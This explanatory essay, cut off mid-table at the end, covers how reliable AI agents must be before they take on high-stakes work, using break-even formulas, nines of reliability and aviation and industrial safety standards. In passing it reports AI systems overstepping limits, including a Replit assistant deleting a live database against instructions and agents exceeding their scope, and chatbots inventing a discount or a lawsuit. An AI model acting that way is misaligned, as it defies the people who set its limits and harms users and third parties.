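# How reliable AI systems must be before they are given high-stakes work

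## What reliability means when work is handed to an AI system

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. Makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors have worked with such probabilities for decades. Reliability is a newer question for AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model (a neural network trained on text) to plan a job, call software tools and change files, databases or accounts. An agent can book a flight, repair code or process a refund. Whether an organisation can leave such a job to an agent depends on how often the agent fails, how much harm a failure does, and whether anyone can catch or undo it.

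The published numbers are hard to compare. Much of the measurement of AI agents centres on a 50 percent success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. These figures count different things as failures and measure them against different units, so a reader needs a few definitions before comparing them.

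### Delegation and assistance

A person delegates a task to an AI system when the system's output takes effect without a person redoing the work. When the system only assists, the person still makes the decision. For example, a lawyer reads the drafted clause before it enters the contract, and a programmer reads the patch before merging it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Chat systems gave their users information and advice, and the users did the work. Someone who delegates gives the system the authority to carry out the task and a good deal of discretion, because a short instruction in plain language leaves most of the choices open.

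*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that delegation assigns responsibility as well as authority, so someone must answer for the outcome. It also lists properties of a task that bear on whether to delegate it, including criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are), verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the result) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects). For example, people can discard an email that an agent has drafted, but they can't undo the effects once the agent has sent it.

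A person who reviews an agent's work before approving it can catch mistakes, so the same agent can be reliable enough to assist people but not to work alone. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without human review. They credit such review for the wide adoption of AI coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable.

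The boundary between sharing a task with an AI system and delegating it is blurry in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. At the "collaborator" level, user and agent share the work and the user can take over at any point. At the "approver" level, the agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. At the "observer" level, the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop. A user who approves everything by reflex has effectively delegated the task, and the framework lists meaningless approvals as an open problem for the approver level. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. In August 2026 the company stopped asking for each action by default on several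 plans, though it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Success rates and nines

A success rate is the share of attempts at a stated kind of task that meet a stated standard. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. Because evidence goes out of date when the model, the prompt or a tool changes, they would have the operator retest whatever the change affects.

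Depending on how failure is defined, an agent can have two quite different but valid success rates on the same set of tasks. Mittal and colleagues point out that an agent can pass its developer's tests and still fail the person who gave it the work, for instance by finishing the job but exceeding its scope. Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a system finds its own reasoning unsupported and refers the matter to a person, but under a test that counts only finished tasks as successes, this is a failure.

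Engineers express high reliability as a number of nines. Two nines means 99 percent, three nines means 99.9 percent, and each further nine divides the failure rate by ten.

| Success rate | Nines | Expected failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 0.1 (one in 100,000) |

The number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − success rate). Everyday usage is looser. For example, Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes 99.95 percent as "three and a half nines", although the formula gives 3.3.

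Raising a system's reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent removes nine of every ten failures, but estimates of the work this takes differ. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demo that works 90 percent of the time has reached only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work again. He thought his five years at Tesla had covered two or three nines. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, says that one increment of reliability may cost a hundred times more than the one before. Both are practitioners' impressions from different kinds of system, and neither comes with data. Even by Karpathy's estimate, an agent that works 90 percent of the time and needs to reach five nines (99.999 percent) has most of the work left to do.

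### The unit behind the figure

A reliability figure of 99 percent is meaningful only if its unit is stated. The unit can be a single step, a whole task, a demand on a standby device or an hour of operation.

The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), a chapter on American defence equipment, shows how engineers choose a measure of reliability. Tanks, submarines and aircraft run continuously, so their makers quote the mean time between failures, or the probability of completing a mission of a given length. A missile flies once, so the natural measure is the probability that a launch succeeds. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is idle for almost its whole life, so the important measure is the probability that it fails when needed.

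Converting between units of reliability requires an assumption, which in defence testing is usually that failures occur at a constant average rate. A system with a mean time between failures of θ hours then has a probability of e^(−t/θ) of running for t hours without a failure. If θ is 100 hours, a vendor could describe the same system as 99 percent reliable over one hour, 67 percent over a 40-hour week or 37 percent over 100 hours.

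A software service with four nines of availability (99.99%) can be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Google mostly measures availability by the share of requests that succeed, rather than by time, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. At 2.5 million requests a day, four nines allow 250 errors a day. An agent that handles ten tasks a day with the same error rate would fail about once in 1,000 days, so its operator may never see a failure.

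For AI agents, the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate is often missing. Pan and colleagues suggest counting exposure in miles, task-hours or tool calls (each time the agent uses a piece of software), depending on the system. They use incident reports without such a count to study causes, but not to estimate rates. A news story about an agent that wiped a database shows that this can happen, but not whether it happens once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million.

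### How errors compound over a long task

Whether reliability is measured per step or per task matters most when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 100 necessary steps and an agent independently gets each one right 99 percent of the time. The chance that it gets them all right and completes the task is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

For a 100-step task to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step must succeed about 99.99 percent of the time, which is the hundredth root of 0.99. As a rule of thumb, a task with ten times as many steps needs one more nine of reliability on each step, or 99.999 percent in this case, to keep the same overall success rate.

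Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for task length. If p is the success rate per step, then pᵗ is the chance of getting through t steps. Setting that equal to a required success rate s and solving for the length H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing about 693. Sinha and colleagues stress the hopeful implication that a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times longer. But if the whole task must succeed 99 percent of the time, the same formula gives a feasible length of only one step for the first agent and ten for the second.

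A related measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a fitted curve predicts an agent will complete at a stated rate, such as 50 or 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

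The arithmetic on steps assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, and that any single failure makes the whole task fail, but both assumptions are often false.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy per turn stays constant over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, 86 percent of runs would still have been correct after 15 turns, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had fallen below 50 percent by then. To find out why, the researchers inserted a chosen share of wrong answers into the history given to the models. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models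 did on later turns. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone also reduced accuracy. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by the inserted errors, so the effect of earlier errors is specific to certain models rather than inherent to long tasks.

An agent that runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the bug has failed a step but can still complete the task. For work with that kind of feedback, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps underestimates how often the agent completes the whole task.

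Dependence between steps can greatly raise or lower the success rate for the whole task. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, the whole-task rate is about 37 percent. If all the failures fall in the same one percent of attempts, perhaps because the agent misread the instructions and got everything after that wrong, the rate is 99 percent. If the failures are spread out so that every attempt contains exactly one, the rate is zero. The backward calculation doesn't depend on how the failures cluster. If each of 100 steps fails at most once in 10,000 attempts, the whole task fails at most once in 100.

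Clustered failures do more harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Two agents that each fail on a tenth of tasks would both fail on 1 task in 100 if their failures were independent, but on 1 in 10 if they always failed on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents running on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often both will fail.

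### Three agents with the same average

Averages hide something else. Imagine three offices, each with an agent that processes invoices and succeeds on 90 percent of them.

In one office, the agent always fails on the same tenth of the invoices, those in foreign currency. Retrying doesn't help, but once the staff notice the pattern, they can send those invoices to a clerk, and the agent handles the rest without failing. The failures are dangerous until someone notices the pattern. The software essay *Five Nine Problems* describes code that failed whenever a certain 16-bit checksum of its input was zero, which happens for one input in 65,536. Code review and limited testing with random inputs both missed the bug. The code was 99.998 percent correct, but it failed within an hour of its first deployment.

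Another office has an agent that fails at random, so an invoice that went through on Monday may fail on Tuesday. A second attempt usually works, but the staff need some way to learn that the first one failed. No rule can predict which tenth of the invoices will fail, so without a check on the results, the staff have to treat every invoice as suspect.

The remaining office has an agent whose failures are nearly all trivial, such as a date in the wrong format or a missing reference number, but once in a thousand invoices it wipes the ledger. Those failures are so rare that they barely affect the average success rate, but they determine whether the office should use the agent at all. An agent with an 85 percent success rate and no such failures would be the better choice. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database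 despite instructions forbidding it. Google makes the same point about a contacts application. A fault that stops profile pictures from loading may produce as many errors as one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else, but only the second justifies taking the whole service down.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone cannot separate such agents, and they score consistency, robustness, predictability and safety apart from it.

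### Ordinary errors and unfamiliar situations

Failures also differ in their source. An ordinary error, which researchers call an in-distribution error, is a failure on a kind of task that the system's training and testing covered well. For example, a customer-service agent might cancel a routine booking but refund the wrong amount. When Rabanser and colleagues tested models on a simulated customer-service desk, incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent violation across all the models.

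An out-of-distribution failure happens in a situation unlike any in the system's training and testing. Suppose volcanic ash closes the airspace for a week and the airline suspends its normal fare rules. The same agent has only handled cancellations under those rules, so it keeps charging stranded passengers a cancellation fee that no longer applies, though it may calculate the amount correctly.

The line between the two is not sharp. Developers seldom know everything in a model's training data, and a situation can combine familiar parts in a new way. The distinction still matters for interpreting a success rate, because a test measures performance on the situations its designers included. According to the National Research Council's chapter, an estimate from one test represents only the circumstances of that test, unless someone uses statistical methods to extrapolate. If an agent scores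 99.9 percent on routine refunds, that score does not measure how reliably it would handle refunds in the week of the ash cloud.

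## How the stakes of a task set the success rate it needs

If an agent's measured success rate holds for the work its operator has in mind, whether that rate is high enough depends on the value of a success and the harm a failure would cause.

### The break-even success rate

Let B be the gain from a successful task and L the loss from a failure that nobody detects. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the operator can expect to gain pB and lose (1 − p)L on each task. Compared with leaving the task undone, delegation pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Solving for p gives

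p > L / (B + L).

If success gains B and failure loses L, the break-even success rate is L/(B + L), and the highest tolerable failure rate is B/(B + L). When L is much larger than B, this failure rate is close to B/L, and the success rate needs about log₁₀(L/B) nines.

For a task that earns $100 when it succeeds, the formula gives these levels:

| Loss from a failure (L) | Break-even success rate | Tolerable failures | Nines |
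|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| $10,000 | 99.01% | 1 in 101 | 2.0 |
| $1 million | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 | 4.0 |

When L is $100, the shortcut B/L gives an acceptable failure rate of 100%, so low-stakes tasks need the full formula. Once L is ten times B, the shortcut is accurate enough for most purposes, giving 1 failure in 10 when the exact figure is 1 in 11. From there, each tenfold increase in L adds about one nine to the required success rate. An operator who can estimate L only to within a factor of ten can therefore work out the required rate to within about one nine.

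L is an average over all undetected failures, and a few expensive ones can account for most of it. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrongly processed invoices cost $10 to put right and the other costs $100,000. L is then about $1,010, and an agent that earns $100 for each invoice it processes correctly must succeed about 91 percent of the time to break even. An operator who has seen only a few failures has probably seen only cheap ones, and if they set L at $10, they will calculate a break-even rate of about 9 percent.

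Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this probability as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This equals H/(B + H), the break-even formula with H in place of L.

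The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the stakes someone has in mind from the threshold they set. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent, but not if it were lower. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. In the same way, a minimum success rate for an AI agent implies a ratio of L to B. If the minimum is 98 percent and is meant as the break-even rate, it implies that a failure does 49 times as much harm as a success does good.

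### When a person would otherwise do the work

Most tasks that a firm might delegate are ones that its staff already do, so the agent's real competitor is a person who also makes mistakes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice. In their model, the value of a way of working is the expected gain from successes, minus the expected loss from failures, minus the cost of doing the work. Subtracting the person's total from the AI's shows that unchecked delegation pays when

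S > (B + L) × (AI failure rate − human failure rate),

where S is the saving in the cost of doing the work. The multiplier is B + L because a failure forfeits the gain as well as causing the loss. When L is much larger than B, the multiplier is roughly L.

Comparing the agent with a person can lower or raise the required success rate. For a task with B = $100 and L = $10,000, the break-even rate against doing nothing is 99 percent. If using the agent instead of the person saves $50 per task, the saving offsets about half a percentage point of extra failures. When the person fails 2 percent of the time, the agent may fail 2.5 percent of the time, so the required rate falls to 97.5 percent. When the person is a careful specialist who fails once in 10,000 tasks, it rises to about 99.5 percent.

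As L grows, the saving matters less. If the agent still saves $50 per task but L is $1 million, the saving covers only one more failure than the person would have in every 20,000 tasks, so the agent has to be practically as reliable as the person it replaces. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) gives a similar condition for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant. The agent must be at least as reliable as the chat assistant, plus any extra cost of using the agent, in time and friction, divided by the cost of a failure. An agent that saves time and friction can therefore be somewhat less reliable than the chat assistant and still be the better choice.

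The comparison only shows whether the agent or the person is better, and both may be bad choices. In the example above, a person who fails 2 percent of the time earns the firm an average of $98 per task but loses it an average of $200. If the task is optional, the firm should stop doing it. The comparison is the right test for work that someone has to do, such as payroll or tax returns.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model to real data, using one clinician's results from a set of diagnostic readings. They counted a reading as a success if it matched expert opinion on all 14 conditions. The clinician working alone succeeded in 44.7 percent of cases and the AI alone in 36.8 percent. If the AI's running cost is negligible, the condition above implies that unchecked delegation is worthwhile only when the cost of a failure (including the forfeited gain) is less than about 13 times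 the cost of the clinician's time on the case, which is a low limit for a medical error. But there were only 38 cases, so the clinician succeeded on just three more than the AI, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test of the model.

The human failure rate is often unknown, and it depends on how hard people try. A commenter on *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper* points out that people don't usually aim for very high reliability. The commenter suggests telling experts to keep testing their work until they are very confident in it, then comparing AI systems with that standard. An agent that is more reliable than a hurried clerk may still be much less reliable than the same clerk double-checking the work.

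### Losses that can ruin the operator

The break-even formula holds only if an operator can average its losses over many tasks. A firm bankrupted by one day's losses can't make them up with later gains.

Suppose a firm with $500,000 in reserves delegates a task that earns $100 and costs $1 million when it goes wrong. The agent fails once in 20,000 tasks, which is about half the break-even failure rate, so each task is worth about $50 on average. But if the agent fails during the first 5,000 tasks, before the firm has earned another $500,000, the firm can't cover the loss. The chance of that is 22 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require an agent that fails no more than about once in 500,000 tasks, about one-fiftieth of the break-even rate.

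The required success rate can also depend on the number of tasks, which isn't in the break-even formula. *Five Nine Problems* observes that larger companies need more nines of reliability, because with a billion users almost anything that can break will break. This holds when one failure can do damage that the accumulated gains don't cover, such as bankruptcy or the loss of an operating licence. Expected value alone doesn't justify a higher rate, because the gains grow with the number of users too.

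When a loss is irreversible, such as a patient's death, putting a dollar value on L is partly a moral judgement, because no payment can undo the loss. A mistaken estimate is also harder to correct. According to *Five Nine Problems*, a team that aims for more nines than a problem needs will move slowly and competitors will reach the market first, while a team that aims for too few can lose customers, face lawsuits and occasionally kill people. An overly cautious team can relax its standard later, which is a reason to err towards more nines when a failure would be permanent.

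### Losses that fall on someone else

The person who decides whether to delegate may bear only a small part of the loss from a failure. Huang and colleagues give an example with invented numbers in which a worker can do a task herself, succeeding 75 percent of the time, or hand it to an AI system that succeeds 65 percent of the time. She gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14, so the AI's lower success rate reduces her expected payoff by 1.4 units. If doing the task herself takes more than 1.4 units of effort, she is better off delegating it without checking. Her employer has 26 units at stake, so its expected payoff falls by 2.6. The employer also gives her effort only 30 percent of the weight she gives it, so it would gain only if the task took her more than 8.7 units of effort. No task in the example takes more than 5, so the employer loses whenever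 she delegates without checking.

Losses can also fall outside the organisation that delegates the work. *The coverage gap* describes a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that had delegated nothing to an AI system. According to the complaint, an AI-written search summary described a nonexistent state lawsuit against the company, and customers who read it cancelled contracts, costing the company $25 million in sales in 2024.

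Courts can move such losses back to the operator. When Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a discount, a judge ordered the airline to honour it, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). But courts can do this only if someone traces the harm to the system. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which summarises a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, notes that AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify or attribute. An operator who expects to avoid paying will set L too low and so accept too low a success rate.

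Falling prices make this worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets scarcer and more expensive, firms have a growing incentive to deploy agents without verifying their work. In the human comparison, each fall in the agent's running cost increases S, so a firm can justify more failures if someone else pays for them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data, so that nobody can skip them to save money. They also worry that only some users could afford careful verification, and propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

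### One fault repeated across many users

If 10,000 firms each give one task a day to an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks, there is one failure a day on average. If the failures are independent, a day with more than five is very rare. But if every firm uses the same model and a single fault affects them all, there are no failures on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and 10,000 failures on the remaining day. Each firm measures the same success rate in both cases and has the same reason to delegate. But each failure does more damage when they all happen at once, because repair staff, courts and hospitals that can handle one failure a day can't handle 10,000.

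Insurance normally lets a firm pay a regular premium instead of bearing a ruinous loss. The insurer can afford this because its customers' losses mostly don't happen together, but when customers rely on the same AI model, one fault can hit many of them at once. According to *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but can't price a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at the same time. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable, but failures that hit many organisations at once much less so.

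The available insurance cover is small compared with the losses that insurers discuss. The reinsurer Munich Re limits its policy for AI model errors to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. PYMNTS reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage. The company has a commercial interest in AI insurance, and some people in the industry call such warnings overblown.

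How often systems with shared components fail together is partly an open question. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker when the decision-makers use systems that share components. Sharing training data reliably made this worse. Sharing a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

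AI systems that many users share can do harm even without a sudden fault. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each one individually. For example, a good job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may be hired by another that makes different mistakes, but if both use the same algorithm, both will reject the applicant. An operator can't detect this from its own success rate, so requirements for widely shared models have to come from someone who can see results across users, such as a regulator, an insurer or the model's developer.

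### Published opinions on how many nines are needed

Several people have named a minimum success rate for delegating work to AI without deriving it from the stakes. The break-even formula gives the stakes that would justify each figure.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher and a main author of its time-horizon work, says in a METR note on the limits of that work (2026) that some "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable" tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. A task needs 98 percent to break even when a failure costs 49 times what a success earns, or $4,900 on a $100 task. Many ordinary business tasks could reach that ratio, so the claim is modest. Verifiability matters because L counts only undetected failures.

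Kwa also warns that doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't double the work it automates. The agent may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complex ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. L can therefore rise as agents improve and take on longer tasks, so a success rate high enough for short jobs may be too low for long ones.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set a much higher threshold in *New Paper*, an essay introducing their study of agent reliability. They think an agent working autonomously in high-stakes settings needs 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before the nature of its failures, such as whether anyone can predict them, stops mattering. If these are break-even rates, a failure costs roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times what a success earns. For a task that earns $100, that is a loss of $100,000 to $10 million. Such ratios are believable for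 an industrial plant, one of their examples, but not for most office work.

The threshold set by Rabanser and colleagues makes more sense when an operator doesn't know how often the worst failures occur. In the invoice example, an operator who knows that one failure in a hundred costs $100,000 can use the average loss and accept a 91 percent success rate. An operator who knows only that such failures are possible may have to treat every failure as one of them, which raises the break-even rate to 99.9 percent. Better knowledge of an agent's failures can thus lower the required success rate by two nines without any change in the agent. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach their threshold, but they list this among the points they could be wrong about.

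A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view, claiming that nines of reliability matter only for driving a car. The commenter compares software, science and engineering to adding improvements to a house, and argues that an agent can eventually build anything if it makes improvements more often than it causes problems. This is the break-even formula with L equal to B, where any success rate above 50 percent gives a net benefit. It applies to work in which people can find and repair each mistake, and the repair takes away about as much value as a success adds.

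A contributor to another LessWrong thread, *George Adams's Shortform*, similarly argues that few people type with more than 99.9 percent accuracy, so the longest task a typical person completes at that level might be a single keystroke. The contributor adds that this hardly matters in a larger task, because people correct their typos. That works for an email draft, but a typo in the dose on a prescription can reach the patient.

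The commenter on the METR plot concedes much of this, saying that large mistakes nobody can fix cancel out any improvements. In a follow-up, the commenter judges unattended agents to be worse than nothing for writing code towards a goal chosen in advance, and suggests measuring how often an agent makes no fatal mistake. This is close to what Rabanser and colleagues recommend, which is to treat severe failures separately. Driving is plainly not the only task with a large L, but there is still disagreement over how many others there are.

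A reader commenting on *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter, puts the success rate needed for autonomous commercial use between 95 and 99.9 percent, depending on the field.

| Opinion | Stated or implied minimum | Implied loss on a $100 task |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter on *How to game the METR plot* | Over 50%, if mistakes are repairable | $100 |
| Reader of *Misplaced panic over AI progress* | 95% to 99.9% | $1,900 to $99,900 |
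| Kwa, for METR | 98% or more, for some tasks | $4,900 or more |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 99.9% to 99.999%, for high-stakes autonomy | About $100,000 to $10 million |

### Five tasks sorted by the formula

The dollar figures below are all assumptions, chosen to show the method. An operator would replace them with its own.

| Task | Assumed gain (B) | Assumed average loss (L) | Break-even success rate | Tolerable failures |
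|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft code for a programmer to review | $100 | $100 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| Customer refund | $20 | $200 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| Tax filing | $300 | $10,000 | 97.1% | 1 in 34 |
| Change to a live database | $100 | $50,000 | 99.8% | 1 in 501 |
| Prescription | $100 | $100,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,001 |

Draft code needs only a low success rate because the programmer reads it before using it, so a bad draft wastes only the time spent reading and discarding it. For refunds, L covers the wrong payment and the complaint that follows. L would be far higher if the agent could pay out any amount. The tax figure includes penalties and an accountant's time to amend the return.

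The database figure averages many small slips with an occasional long outage. If a typical failure wiped data that had no backup, L might be $1 million and the agent would need a 99.99 percent success rate. A working backup would bring the required rate back down.

The prescription estimate assumes that one error in 50 does serious harm, valued at $5 million, and that the rest do none. Someone has to write the prescription, so it is fairer to compare the agent with a doctor. If we also assume that the doctor makes an error in one prescription out of 200 and that the agent saves $50 per prescription, the agent may fail about 0.55 percent of the time, and the success rate it needs falls from 99.9 to about 99.5 percent. But the clinic keeps the $50 while the patients bear the risk of the extra errors, so they could reasonably insist that the agent at least match the doctor.

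These estimates are too rough to rank tasks with similar stakes. If a botched refund cost $700 rather than $200, refunds would need about the same success rate as tax filing. But the estimates are good enough for the approach VentureBeat advises, which is to sort workflows into low, medium and high impact tiers and set a reliability target for each.

The table also considers each task on its own. If a million people used the same tax agent at its break-even rate of 97.1 percent, about 29,000 of them would file a wrong return. If those errors all came from one misread rule, they would reach the tax authority in the same season.

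## What failure rates high-stakes fields accept

Dollar estimates like these give an operator only a rough target. Some industries have had decades to decide how often a dangerous failure may happen, and their regulators and standards bodies have published limits.

### Aircraft systems

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its rules for large aircraft require failures with worse effects to be less likely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, sorts failures into five classes and gives a limit for each as an average probability per flight hour.

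| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
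| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each step in severity from minor to catastrophic divides the acceptable probability of failure by 100. By the logic of the break-even formula, regulators treat each class as about 100 times as harmful as the one below it, and a catastrophic failure as a million times as harmful as a minor one. Rabanser and colleagues give a severe violation only four times the weight of a mild one when they score the harm AI agents do, but they use the weights to describe an agent's violations, not to decide whether the agent is acceptable.

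The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators' work on Concorde. In the 1960s they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million per hour for all system failures together. Checking every failure against a shared total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one in a billion per hour.

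*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the figure of one in a billion per hour another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million flight hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. For the fleet to finish its working life without a catastrophic failure, each must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour. Rushby notes that these assumptions are out of date, because manufacturers now build some types in the thousands and airlines fly them more intensively and for longer. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service.

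This limit, which people often shorten to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, applies to each possible catastrophic failure separately rather than to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures could therefore average one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours and still comply. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals.

The FAA also restricts how manufacturers may average failure probabilities. If a failure matters only during landing, they can't divide its probability by the hours of a long flight. They must use the probability per flight, as if the flight lasted one hour. If they designed the aircraft to fly in cloud, they should usually assume it is in cloud when the failure happens. Under a similar rule for AI agents, an operator who bought the earlier invoice agent to handle foreign currency would have to judge it on foreign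 invoices alone, rather than on its average across all invoices.

Besides meeting the numerical limit, an aircraft design must also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe, unless experienced engineers would agree that the failure won't happen. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, so if two flight computers share a design flaw, their failures count as one. By the same reasoning, a second AI agent running on the same model wouldn't count as a backup for the first, given the evidence that such agents tend to fail together.

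### Why aircraft software has no failure probability

Software on an aircraft has no failure-rate limit of its own. Developers follow an industry guideline, DO-178C, which assigns each piece of software to one of five levels according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Rushby counts 66 objectives for Level A in the previous edition, DO-178B, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. The objectives include reviews, tests that the developer can trace back to written requirements, and strict control of changes. At each of these four levels, someone independent of the development team must carry out some of the objectives.

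Nobody can test complex software completely. Engineers can test a simple device in every state it can be in, but with complex functions, according to the FAA, they may be unable to list all the states or may find too many to test. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that measuring the failure rate directly would not solve the problem, because statistical methods would need an impractical amount of testing to show that life-critical software is reliable enough.

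The aircraft's limits are failure rates, but the software objectives all concern correctness, and Rushby points out that it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. The best explanation he knows is that the evidence supports a claim that the software is perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be sure of that, but an engineer can reasonably think Level A software more likely to be perfect than Level B software. The chance that the software is imperfect then gives a basis for estimating how likely it is to fail.

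The scheme had a very good record in 2011, when Rushby wrote that nobody had blamed a crash in passenger service on software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its designers had specified. Rushby had already observed that most errors in aircraft software come from wrong requirements, and comparing code with its requirements can't reveal those errors.

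AI agents fit this scheme badly. Developers train a language model on examples instead of writing code to implement each detailed requirement, so they have little to trace. The argument from perfection also fails, because an agent that gets one task in 50 wrong is known to be imperfect. Its operator must therefore rely on measured failure rates and take on the testing burden that Butler and Finelli describe.

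### Industrial safety systems

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level has two limits on failure, in different units, one for systems that act rarely and one for systems that act all the time.

| Level | Systems needed at most once a year: dangerous failures per demand | Systems needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
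|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
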